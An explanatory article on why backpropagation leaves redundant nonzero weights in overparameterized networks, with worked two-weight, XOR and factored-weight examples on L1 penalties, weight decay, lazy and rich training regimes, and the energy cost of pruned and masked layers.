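# Overparameterization in deep neural networks: why backpropagation keeps redundant weights and what it costs in energy

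## Weights, backpropagation and what counts as too many weights

Overparameterization means giving an artificial neural network more adjustable numbers, or weights, than its task or training data requires. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) describe deep networks as traditionally dense and overparameterized, and write that this requires extra memory and computation during both training and use. Computation uses electricity, so unnecessary weights may also waste electricity, depending on what the weights do and how they get their values.

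### From input to output

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds one number, its activity. The activities of the first layer are the input. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, 784 units each hold the brightness of one pixel. A unit in the next layer multiplies each activity in the previous layer by a separate number called a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. There is one weight for each connection between two units. A bias acts like a weight on an input that always equals 1, and most counts of weights include the biases. The simple function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without a nonlinear function such as this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The activities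 of the last layer are the output.

The toy task XOR shows the whole procedure. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No single unit can do this. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* that a network with two units in a middle ("hidden") layer can. Suppose one hidden unit adds the two inputs, the other adds them and subtracts 1, and the output is the first activity minus twice the second. Inputs of 1 and 1 give hidden activities of 2 and 1, and an output of 2 − 2 = 0. Inputs of 1 and 0 give hidden activities of 1 and 0, and an output of 1. The network has nine weights: four from inputs to hidden units, two from hidden units to the output, and three biases.

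Larger networks repeat the same arithmetic more times. In *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024), Schoots, Jackson and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and 10 outputs. Multiplying the sizes of neighbouring layers gives 235,200 + 30,000 + 1,000 = 266,200 weights, not counting biases. Doubling the width of both hidden layers more than doubles the total, to 592,400, because the connections between those layers quadruple. By comparison, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, according to its developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

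### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

Training sets a network's weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what training requires: a network, a set of examples, a measure of performance, starting weights, and a rule for changing them. The measure of performance is usually a loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. A common choice is half the squared difference between output and answer, averaged over the examples.

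The starting weights are random. One popular recipe, Glorot initialization, draws each weight from the range −a to a, where a = √(6 / (n_in + n_out)), and n_in and n_out are the numbers of units in the sending and receiving layers. For the first layer of the digit classifier, the range is about ±0.074. If all the weights started at zero, almost all of their gradients would be zero and training would stall. Units in a layer that started with identical weights would also get identical updates and stay identical. Because the starting weights are random, practically every connection has a nonzero weight before training begins.

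Gradient descent then improves on the random values. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and gradient descent moves the weight a small step the opposite way:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. One could estimate each gradient by changing one weight slightly and running the network again, but the digit classifier would then need about 266,000 runs for a single step. Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation this takes as comparable to that of a single forward pass.

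It works by giving every unit an error signal, δ, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that unit's total increases. With the squared loss and a plain sum at the output, the output's error signal is the output minus the right answer. For a hidden unit, backpropagation takes the error signals of all the units it feeds, multiplies each by the connecting weight, adds them up, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own function (1 for a ReLU with a positive total, 0 for one with a negative total):

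δ(hidden unit) = slope × Σ (w × δ of the unit at the other end)

The gradient of any weight is then a product of two numbers, the activity x of the sending unit and the error signal δ of the receiving unit. Put into the rule for gradient descent, this gives the update that neural networks live by:

new w = w − η × x × δ

The XOR network from earlier could start with arbitrary weights of 0.5 and 0.3 into one hidden unit, 0.2 and 0.1 into the other, and 0.8 and −0.5 into the output, with all biases at zero. For inputs 1 and 0, the hidden activities are 0.5 and 0.2, and the output is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The right answer is 1, so the output's error signal is −0.7. The hidden units' error signals are 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56 and −0.5 × −0.7 = 0.35. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight from the active input to the first hidden unit rises from 0.5 to 0.556, and the one to the second hidden unit falls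 from 0.2 to 0.165. Both output weights and all three biases also change, and the output for the same inputs rises from 0.30 to 0.52. The two weights from the second input don't change because that input was 0, but the next example, with inputs 0 and 1, changes them, so every weight in the network has changed after two examples.

A third hidden unit, which XOR does not need, adds four more weights, and their updates come from the same product, x × δ. That product has no term for whether a weight is necessary or duplicates what other weights already do. The weight changes whenever the sending unit is active and the error signal is not zero. Adam, the usual refinement of gradient descent, rescales each step according to the weight's past gradients, but it starts from the same product. The updates shrink to zero as the error signals do, and the surplus weights then stay where the last step left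 them. Nothing pulls them toward zero unless engineers add something like weight decay or an L1 penalty.

Some weights get no updates. If a ReLU unit's total is negative for every training example, its slope and error signal are 0, so gradient descent can no longer change the weights into it. Such a unit is called dead. The weights from a pixel that is blank in every training image also get no updates, if blank pixels enter the network as zeros. But a weight that is never updated keeps its random starting value, which isn't zero either. Ordinary software still does the arithmetic for these weights. Badour, van Keulen and Mocanu (2026) explain in *Beyond Masked Sparsity* that standard backpropagation computes a gradient for every weight in a layer.

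### Two meanings of "overparameterized"

Writers use "overparameterized" in two senses and do not always make clear which they mean. In the first sense, a network has more weights than training examples. Statisticians have long worried about this because a curve with as many adjustable numbers as data points can pass through every point and still predict badly between them. Large networks often predict well anyway, and in a pattern researchers call double descent, the error on new data falls a second time as the network grows. In the second sense, a network has more weights than the smallest network that could do the same task.

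Comparing a network's size with what its task requires is harder, because for most real tasks nobody knows the smallest network that would work. Hoefler and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to train a network that is too large and then compress it. Artificial tasks allow a cleaner measurement. In the "teacher-student" experiments of Sandbrink and colleagues, a student network trains to match the answers of a teacher network. The teacher's size fixes how many units suffice, and the ratio of the student's units to the teacher's measures the excess. However, Sandbrink and colleagues cite earlier work in which students with twice as many units as a hard teacher still rarely matched it, so units that the finished solution does not need may still help training reach it.

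A network can be overparameterized because it has more weights than training examples or because it has more than it needs, and one does not imply the other. The XOR network has nine weights for only four examples, but it needs all its hidden units. The smallest digit classifier that Schoots and colleagues trained had about 24,000 weights, fewer than half the number of training images, yet they could set around 30% of those weights to zero without substantially harming its performance.

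Large language models also have far fewer weights than training examples, if each token (a word or a piece of one) counts as an example. The openly documented model Olmo 3 has a version with 32 billion weights, trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens according to the report *Olmo 3* (2025), or roughly 170 tokens per weight. The ratio recommended in an influential 2022 recipe was 20, and many models now go well beyond it. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) cites a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 21 per weight, which is close to the 2022 ratio. But it uses only 49 billion of its weights for any one token, so it had about 670 training tokens per active weight.

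Tokens are not independent examples, since much text is repetitive, but they outnumber the weights by a wide margin. Comparing the training data with the model's storage capacity leads to the same conclusion. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that a language model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, could store about a fiftieth of a bit for each token of its training data. The estimate comes from models trained on synthetic data, and applying it to a model this large is an extrapolation, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Relative to the amount of training data, then, these models are not overparameterized.

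That leaves open whether they have more weights than their task needs. A network either computes XOR or doesn't, but next-word prediction is never perfect, so an extra weight can always help a little. For language, "needed" therefore has to mean needed for a given level of performance.

### Pruning, sparsity and energy

Pruning tests for redundancy directly by setting chosen weights of a trained network to zero, or removing whole units or layers, and measuring performance again. A weight is redundant if it can be removed, alone or with others, with little loss in performance. Sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, and density is the share that are not, so 90% sparsity means 10% density. How redundant a network appears depends on how much loss researchers tolerate, how they choose which weights to remove, and whether they retrain the network afterwards. Schoots and colleagues,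 for instance, removed the smallest weights in steps of 2% per layer, without retraining, and treated a 5% drop in accuracy as the limit.

Redundant weights can increase energy use in both training and inference. Training repeatedly runs a forward pass, a backward pass and a weight update over the full set of training examples. Inference, the use of the finished model to get an answer, needs only the forward pass. A developer trains a given model once, apart from trial runs and later adjustments, but inference uses energy every time somebody queries the model. Energy use at both stages is usually measured in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. A ten-watt lamp uses that much in six minutes. Household electricity bills use kilowatt-hours, each equal to 1,000 watt-hours.

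On the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of this work, removing 90% of the weights saves less than 90% of the energy. Removing a whole unit shrinks the tables of weights on either side of it, but removing scattered weights leaves a table of the same size with zeros in it. Most software for sparse networks keeps the full table and applies a mask, a second table of ones and zeros that marks which weights count, so the processor still multiplies by every zero. Badour and colleagues measured the effect on a single layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a size they call routine in large language models, by comparing masking with their own software, which stores only the nonzero weights. At 90% sparsity, their software used 72% less energy than the masked layer, but only 35% less than an ordinary layer with all its weights in place. These figures imply that the masked layer used more than twice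 the energy of the unpruned one. Storing only the nonzero weights also has overhead, because each one needs its row and column recorded next to its value, three numbers in place of one.

Overparameterization wastes electricity only if training uses every weight, many of those weights are unnecessary, and the unnecessary ones use energy that a smaller or sparser network would save. Evidence could disprove any of these three claims.

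## Two weights and one data point: why gradient descent leaves both nonzero

A model with two weights is enough to check the first of these claims, that training uses every weight. It has two inputs, no hidden layer and no bias, and its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2. The only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 5, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit it perfectly. They are the pairs with w1 + 2 × w2 = 5, such as (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The pair (0, 2.5) also fits, and it needs only one multiplication per answer because its first weight is zero. The model is overparameterized in both senses, since it has more weights than training examples and one weight would be enough.

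### Training without a penalty

Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (1, 2) rather than to the sparse pair. The first output is 0, so the error signal is −5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights move to (0.5, 1). The output is then 2.5 and the error signal −2.5. The error halves at every step, and the next two steps move the weights to (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). Each weight moves in proportion to its input, so the second always moves twice as far as the first, and the pair follows a straight line from the origin.

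Of all the exact fits, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squared weights. Every exact fit has the form (1 + 2t, 2 − t) for some number t, and its squares add up to 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t is 0. The sparse pair has t = −0.5 and a sum of 6.25. Squaring makes one large weight add more to the sum than two moderate ones, so the fit with the smallest sum uses both weights.

The same holds for any linear model with more weights than examples, as Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning*. The gradient is always a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by some number, so weights that start at zero remain such a sum throughout training. The weights of a model with a million weights and a thousand examples therefore stay in a thousand-dimensional subspace. Only one point in that subspace fits every example, and it has the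 smallest sum of squared weights of any fit. The proof assumes that training reaches zero error.

Real training starts from random weights, and part of those starting values remains in the final weights. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), the first output is 0.1 and has to rise by 4.9. The weights again move only in the direction (1, 2), this time by 0.98 times that vector, and end at (1.28, 1.86). The starting point is the sum of (0.02, 0.04), which lies along the input direction, and (0.28, −0.14), which is at right angles to it. The second part adds nothing to the output, since 0.28 − 2 × 0.14 = 0, so the gradient never changes it. The final weights are therefore (1, 2) plus (0.28, −0.14).

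In general, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the exact fit closest to its start. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes this as a mild form of regularization, because training does not enlarge the leftover. But the leftover affects the output for other inputs. For the input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) give an output of 1 and the weights (1.28, 1.86) give 1.28. The training example provides no reason to prefer either answer.

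### Weight decay and the L1 penalty

Engineers can add a penalty to the loss to make weights smaller. Weight decay of strength λ adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which pulls each weight toward zero with a force of λ times its size. An L1 penalty of strength λ adds λ times the sum of the absolute values, which pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with the same force, λ. Linear regression with weight decay is called ridge regression, and linear regression with an L1 penalty is called the lasso.

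Training stops where weight decay's pull toward zero balances the push from the error. Let e be the shortfall, 5 minus the output. The push is then e on the first weight and 2e on the second. Under weight decay of strength 1, balance requires w1 = e and w2 = 2e. The output is then 5e, so e = 5 − 5e, which gives e = 0.83 and weights of (0.83, 1.67). The output is 4.17, slightly below the target, and both weights are nonzero. The starting weights no longer matter, because at a learning rate of 0.1 weight decay shrinks the leftover from them by 10% at every step. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves more generally that with a small amount of weight decay, gradient descent ends close to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, wherever it starts.

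Under an L1 penalty of strength 1, balance would require e = 1 for the first weight and 2e = 1 for the second. These conditions conflict, so only one weight can stay nonzero, and it is the second, which gets twice the push. It settles at 2.25, where 2e = 1 and the output is 4.5. The push on the first weight is then 0.5, too weak to overcome the penalty's pull of 1, so that weight stays at exactly zero. When training starts from (0, 0), the first weight rises to 0.665 in four steps while the error is still large, then falls by up to 0.04 a step and reaches zero at step 22.

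The difference comes from what happens near zero. When a weight has shrunk to 0.01, weight decay of strength 1 pulls on it with a force of only 0.01, while the L1 penalty still pulls with a force of 1. Weight decay can hold a weight at exactly zero only if the loss has no slope there at all. An L1 penalty does so whenever the slope is smaller than λ, a rule that Fleuret gives in the lecture notes *L2 and L1 penalties*. Changing the strength does not change the pattern:

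| Strength | Weights with weight decay | Weights with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.98, 1.96) | (0, 2.48) |
| 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | (0, 2.25) |
| 5 | (0.50, 1.00) | (0, 1.25) |
| 10 | (0.33, 0.67) | (0, 0) |

Tibshirani (1996) introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* and used a drawing for two weights to explain why it sets some weights to zero. All pairs with the same sum of squares lie on a circle around the origin, and all pairs with the same sum of absolute values lie on a diamond with its corners on the axes. In this example, a growing circle first touches the line of exact fits at (1, 2), while a growing diamond first touches it with a corner, at (0, 2.5). A circle has no corners, so ridge regression rarely produces zeros. In data on prostate cancer patients, Tibshirani's lasso kept three of eight measurements and set the weights of the other five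 to zero.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, point out that when there are more weights than data points, the lasso keeps at most as many weights as there are data points. This fits the example, where there is one data point and the lasso keeps one weight. They consider this a limitation because a study of gene activity may measure thousands of genes in fewer than 100 patients, and the lasso would then have to drop genes that matter, while ridge regression keeps all the genes.

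Getting exact zeros in a neural network also requires a change to the ordinary L1 step, which can jump back and forth across zero. Fleuret adds a rule that stops the step at zero, and the 22-step run above uses the same rule. With it, Fleuret trained a small image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits. The error on new digits was 6.4% without a penalty, 6.8% with a penalty that set 11% of the weights to zero, 10.1% with one that zeroed 62%, and 51.6% with one that zeroed 94%. These look like noisy single runs, since a penalty that zeroed 31% of the weights gave a higher error, 12.8%, than the one that zeroed 62%. Fleuret also notes that penalties on the weights have only a limited impact in large-scale deep learning.

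### Many identical inputs

Gradient descent spreads the fit across more weights in larger models. Suppose a model has m inputs that all equal 1, and the target is also 1. One weight of 1 and m − 1 zeros would fit. But because the inputs are equal, gradient descent from zero gives every weight the same update at every step, so each ends at 1/m. With a million inputs, each weight ends at 0.000001, and the model needs a million multiplications to compute an output that a single weight could produce with one.

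Any one of these weights is redundant. With 1,000 of them, removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0.999. But they are all the same size, so there are no small ones to pick out, and removing half halves the output. Retraining the remaining 500 would bring the output back to 1, with each weight at 0.002.

An L1 penalty does not remove the redundant weights here. Zou and Hastie prove that weight decay gives identical inputs equal weights, while an L1 penalty is the same however the total is divided among them, provided that no two have opposite signs. Gradient descent from zero with an L1 penalty weaker than 1 therefore also ends with m equal, nonzero weights. The penalty produced a zero in the two-weight model because one input was more effective than the other, whereas these inputs are equally effective.

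Whether the sharing is wasteful depends on the inputs, and a weight that the training examples do not require may still improve predictions on new ones. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) describe a case where only 500 inputs matter and the model learns from 5,000 examples. As they add irrelevant inputs, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights gives them weight too, until it predicts new data no better than a model that always answers 0. They call this "bleeding". In another case, every input is a slightly noisy copy of the number 1, and adding inputs improves the predictions. If each of 1,000 copies has a weight of 0.001, most of their noise cancels out, which would not happen with a single weight of 1. Very sparse fits also tend to fit the noise in the training data.

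With random starting values the shares are uneven. For 1,000 inputs and one output, Glorot initialization draws each weight from between about −0.077 and 0.077. Training then needs to change each one by only one or two thousandths, so the final weights are mostly determined by their random starting values.

### Why exact zeros have probability zero

Random starts also give a general reason to expect nonzero weights. Without a penalty, the two-weight model ends with w1 = 0 only if its starting weights satisfy w2 = 2·w1 + 2.5 exactly. These starting points form a line, which has no area, so the probability of starting on it is zero for any continuous distribution of starting weights. When the starting weights are drawn uniformly from the Glorot range of ±1.41, the first weight ends within 0.01 of zero in about one run in 180, and within 0.001 in about one run in 1,800.

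The argument extends to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses it to show that two different prompts practically never produce the same internal state, because that would take an exact coincidence among the weights. The initial weights have a continuous distribution. A gradient step can stretch, squeeze or bend this distribution, but except in cases that have probability zero, it cannot flatten a solid region into a surface. The distribution is therefore still continuous after any finite number of steps, and an exact coincidence, such as a particular weight being exactly 0, still has probability zero. In the two-weight model, each step at a learning rate of 0.1 halves the area of any patch of starting points, so the area stays above zero after any finite number of steps.

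The proof requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and step sizes below 1. It also assumes that weights have unlimited precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which reaches a similar result, acknowledges that floating-point arithmetic does not strictly meet this condition. Rounding weights to a format with only 16 possible values, as some engineers do to save memory, can turn many small weights into exact zeros. Fleuret's rule for the L1 penalty is designed to map a whole range of values to a single point, which breaks the argument. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 1, every weight that would otherwise land between −0.1 and 0.1 becomes 0.

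The probability-zero result explains why trained networks contain almost no exact zeros, but it does not show how many of their weights matter. A weight of one ten-millionth counts as nonzero, although removing it would probably change nothing.

### What carries over to deep networks

The example carries over most directly to a network's first layer. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) shows that, in a network with one hidden layer, the first layer's gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those inputs. The extreme case is an input that is always zero, like a pixel that is blank in every training image. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spec2Weights* that no amount of further data of the same kind can teach a network what such an input means. Its weights change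 only if weight decay shrinks them.

That shrinking is slow and never quite reaches zero. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on adapting a language model to Indian languages, the developers tried to freeze some of the model's weights by setting their gradients to zero, but weight decay still shrank them by about 4% over 8,000 steps. At that rate, a weight halves about every 136,000 steps. Even so, the drift lowered the model's score on a commonsense reasoning test to 34%, and the score returned to 79% once they fixed the problem.

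Deep networks also have sparse solutions that gradient descent does not find. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from a description of the task, without training. One network does arithmetic and logic on pairs of 8-bit numbers. It is correct on all 327,680 possible inputs, and only 626 of its 8,840 weights are nonzero. Another checks filled-in Sudoku grids with 2,674 nonzero weights out of 177,878. These networks correspond to the sparse solution (0, 2.5) in the two-weight model. If the same networks were trained in the ordinary way from random values, nearly every weight would be nonzero, whether or not they learned the task.

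The result about the smallest sum of squares carries over to neural networks only in part. Gerbelot and colleagues explain that when a network's layers are extremely wide, or its starting weights are very large, its output can depend almost linearly on its weights throughout training. Gradient descent then finds the fit closest to its start, as in the example. Outside those conditions it may not. Li, Hegde and colleagues (2021) show in *Implicit Sparse Regularization* that if each effective weight is the product of several trained ones, gradient descent that starts from small weights and stops early can reach a sparse solution.

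The choice of optimizer also affects the final weights. In the two-weight model, the second gradient is always twice the first, but Adam's rescaling cancels the difference, so both weights move equally. Starting from zero, Adam ends at about (1.67, 1.67) instead of gradient descent's (1, 2), and both weights are still nonzero.

The starting weights do not always leave a trace in the final ones. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network of two ReLU units that learns to copy another such network from unlimited random data. If the starting weights are small, the two units first become nearly identical and only later separate. From almost every start, they end with exactly the weights of the network they are copying. Nothing of the starting weights remains because the inputs point in every direction.

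Language models are closer to this case than to the two-weight one, since they train on many more tokens than they have weights. But even when the data determine every weight, the weights are rarely exactly zero. Adding a second example to the two-weight model, with inputs (1, 0) and target 0, leaves (0, 2.5) as the only exact fit. If noise changes that target to 0.01, the only exact fit becomes (0.01, 2.495), and both weights are nonzero again.

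## When gradient descent does find sparse answers

The two-weight model from the previous section ends close to the sparse answer (0, 2.5) if we write each weight w as u² − v², train u and v instead of w, and start all four of these factors at the same size α. The model can still represent the same pairs of weights, and the only training example still has inputs (1, 2) and target 5, so the change only affects which exact fit gradient descent reaches. It also makes the model more like a deep network, where the weights along a signal's path through the layers multiply one another.

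### A weight made of two squares

Both weights start at α² − α² = 0. Let e again be the shortfall, 5 minus the output. The push on a weight with input x is e × x, so by the chain rule the push on u is 2 × e × x × u and the push on v is −2 × e × x × v. Each factor's push is proportional to the factor's own size, which makes its growth or decay exponential. With very small steps,

u = α × exp(x × s / 2) and v = α × exp(−x × s / 2),

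where s is four times the shortfall added up over the whole of training. Squaring and subtracting gives

w = α² × (exp(x × s) − exp(−x × s)) = 2α² × sinh(x × s).

Both weights share the same s because there is only one example. Training stops when the model fits that example, which means s has to satisfy 2α² × (sinh(s) + 2 × sinh(2s)) = 5. Solving for s at different starting sizes gives:

| Starting size α | s | Final weights |
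|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | (1.0, 2.0) |
| 1 | 0.447 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | 2.74 | (0.155, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | 5.06 | (0.016, 2.49) |

At α = 10 the factors barely change. The second weight's u goes from 10 to 10.05 and its v from 10 to 9.95, which is enough to make the difference of their squares 2. The rate at which the weights respond to the gradient therefore stays nearly constant, and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression. It ends at (1, 2), the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

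At α = 0.01, the second weight's u grows 158-fold, to 1.58. The first weight's u has half the growth rate, so it grows only by the square root of 158, about 12.6-fold, to 0.126. By then the second weight has almost closed the shortfall, so almost no gradient remains to increase the first. Squaring 0.126 gives a first weight of about 0.016.

For small α, the first weight ends at about 1.58 × α, so making α ten times smaller makes the final weight about ten times smaller. The weight never reaches zero, because an exponential is never zero. All four factors are still nonzero at the end, although one number would be enough.

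### Lazy and rich training

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyzed this model for any number of inputs. They call training from large initial weights the "kernel" or "lazy" regime, in which the weights move so little, relative to their size, that the network acts like a linear model with fixed features. Training from small initial weights is the "rich" regime, in which the features change.

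Their theorem shows that, among all exact fits, gradient descent finds the one that minimizes the sum, over all weights, of α² × q(w/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2). When the weights are small compared with α², q(z) is close to z²/4, and training picks the fit with the smallest sum of squares. When they are large compared with α², the sum behaves more and more like the sum of absolute values, which the lasso minimizes. Choosing the starting size α therefore has much the same effect as choosing between weight decay and an L1 penalty, although the loss contains no penalty.

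A moderately large α is enough to reach the lazy answer, but getting close to the lasso's answer can take an exponentially small one. The example above was easier because one input was twice as large as the other. With inputs (1.8, 2), the lasso's answer is still (0, 2.5), but α = 0.01 gives about (0.70, 1.87), and getting the first weight down to 0.016 would take an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Woodworth and colleagues find that α no longer has to be exponentially small in deeper models, where each weight is a difference of cubes or higher powers.

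Training takes longer to get going when the initial weights are very close to zero, because every gradient vanishes at zero. But the rich regime needs less data when the true function is sparse. If only r of d inputs matter, about r × log d examples are enough, whereas the lazy regime needs on the order of d.

Width also matters, because in a model with k parallel paths from input to output, the regime depends on the size of the starting output multiplied by √k. A wide network can therefore train lazily even if its starting output is small, and widening a network without shrinking its starting weights to match makes a sparse answer less likely. In experiments with deep ReLU networks, the standard starting sizes were at the edge of the lazy regime. Real training probably falls between the lazy and rich regimes, and *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) treats richness as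 a matter of degree to be measured.

### Why a fully connected first layer cannot favour sparse answers

There is a more general obstacle that more data does not remove. A list of d input values can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) call a learning algorithm rotation invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the new input together leaves its predictions unchanged.

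Gradient descent on any network with a fully connected first layer has this property, provided the first layer's starting weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent draws from a normal distribution. The later layers can be anything. A first-layer unit depends on an input only through the weighted sum w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 and so on, which stays the same if the weights and inputs rotate together. Each update to the unit's weights is a multiple of the input, so when the inputs rotate, the updates rotate with them. If the starting weights are rotated too, which is just as likely under a symmetric distribution, the network trained on rotated data has rotated first-layer weights and the same outputs at every step.

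The main argument of the proof starts from the fact that rotating a sparse target generally makes it dense. For example, a target that depends only on the first of two inputs has weights (1, 0), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). A rotation-invariant algorithm does equally well on both targets, and on the targets in every other direction. It therefore can't do better on the sparse target than the best possible algorithm does when the direction is unknown and every direction is equally likely.

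For squared error the limit is explicit. Suppose the answer equals the first of d inputs plus noise of variance σ², and there are m × d training examples. Every rotation-invariant algorithm then has an expected error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of at least

((d − 1)/d) × σ²/(σ² + m).

With 1,024 inputs, noise of variance 1 and 100 examples per input (m = 100), the minimum error for a rotation-invariant algorithm is 0.0099, compared with 1 for always answering 0. For a simple algorithm that is not rotation invariant, Warmuth and colleagues prove an upper bound of 0.0010 in the same setting, with 95% probability. Too little data doesn't explain the gap, since the network has far more examples than inputs. The gap depends on noise, because plain linear regression recovers the sparse target exactly from as many clean examples as there are inputs.

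The limit doesn't apply to the "spindly" network either. This network replaces each first-layer weight with a product u × v of two trained numbers, much like the factored model above. The gradient for each factor depends on the size of the other, so training depends on the individual input axes, which a rotation would mix together. Weights that start growing early grow faster, while the others stay near their small initial values.

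Two conditions limit this result. The proof assumes that the inputs have a rotationally symmetric distribution, which real data don't have. The spindly network's advantage also depends on stopping training early. When there are more examples than weights, both kinds of training eventually reach the same least-squares fit, which includes the noise. The spindly network gets very close to the sparse target before that, while ordinary gradient descent learns the signal and the noise at the same rate.

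To see whether the effect shows up in asymmetric data, Warmuth and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The ordinary and spindly versions both reached 85% accuracy. They then doubled the number of inputs by adding noise pixels to every image. The spindly version stayed at 85%, while the ordinary one fell to 71%, and its weights on the noise pixels were almost as large as those on the image pixels.

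Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, extended the result to logistic loss, the usual loss for yes-or-no classification. Sampling the labels creates enough noise on its own, because an input with a 70% chance of the label "yes" still appears in training with only a yes or a no. With n examples and s relevant inputs out of d, rotation-invariant algorithms have an excess error of at least a constant times (d − 1)/n, while the spindly network with early stopping reaches the order of s × log d / n. If the examples were labelled with the true probabilities, the ordinary model would recover the sparse target too.

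The theorem does not cover the common convolutional image classifiers, because their first-layer units each receive only a small patch of the image. It also does not cover Adam, another common choice, because Adam rescales each weight separately. However, Warmuth and colleagues find that Adam and the related Adagrad follow paths that bend away from sparse targets. This is consistent with the two-weight model, where Adam reached (1.67, 1.67).

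### When weight decay removes whole units

Weight decay can produce zeros when weights multiply each other, though it doesn't in a linear model. Suppose w = u × v, and weight decay adds λ/2 × (u² + v²) to the loss. The pairs (4, 1) and (2, 2) both give w = 4, but half the sum of their squares is 8.5 for the first pair and 4 for the second. For any given product, the penalty is smallest when both factors have the same absolute value, and it then equals λ times the absolute value of w. Weight decay on the factors is therefore equivalent to an L1 penalty on the weight, a result that *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) traces through several earlier papers. In the two-weight model with λ = 1, the loss is lowest at (0, 2.25), the same point as with the L1 penalty.

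The same holds for a whole ReLU unit. Doubling its bias and all its incoming weights while halving all its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, show that weight decay therefore favours incoming and outgoing weights of equal length (the square root of the sum of their squares). The penalty for a unit is then the product of the two lengths, a kind of penalty statisticians call the group lasso. It acts on all of a unit's weights together, and at the minimum of the loss many units typically have only zero weights. Mathematicians found an early version of this link between weight decay and the group lasso in 1998, but it became well known only after its rediscovery in 2015.

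Zeros of this kind would be the useful ones for saving energy, because whole units could be removed. But these results describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces the sparse solutions that theory predicts. However, *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments in which training for many steps did leave whole units unused.

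The two-weight model suggests how both can be right. Once the second weight has settled at 2.25, the shortfall is 0.5, and the data push the first weight's factors away from zero half as hard as weight decay pulls them toward it. At a learning rate of 0.1, the factors shrink by 5% a step and their product halves about every seven steps. After 200 steps the product has shrunk by a factor of nearly a billion, but it still isn't zero. Weight decay can also be far weaker than this, as it was in the language model for Indian languages.

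Whether the weight penalty includes the biases also affects sparsity. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, studied ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer that fit every data point with the smallest possible weights. If the penalty includes the biases, there is only one such fit, and under some conditions on the data it is among the fits that need the fewest units. If the penalty leaves out the biases, as some training recipes do, there can be fits with any number of units that have an equally small penalty.

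### When noise removes whole units

In practice, training computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to each step. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this noise can switch units off. Once a unit's bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights are all zero, they stay zero, just as units with identical weights stay identical.

Near a state where a unit is switched off, the average update and the noise are both proportional to the distance from that state, so each step roughly multiplies the distance by a random number. Suppose that number is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Its average is 1.05, so the average distance grows, but one step of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.9, and over many steps the distance almost certainly shrinks toward zero. Noise can therefore hold a unit at zero even when the average loss would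 be lower with the unit switched on.

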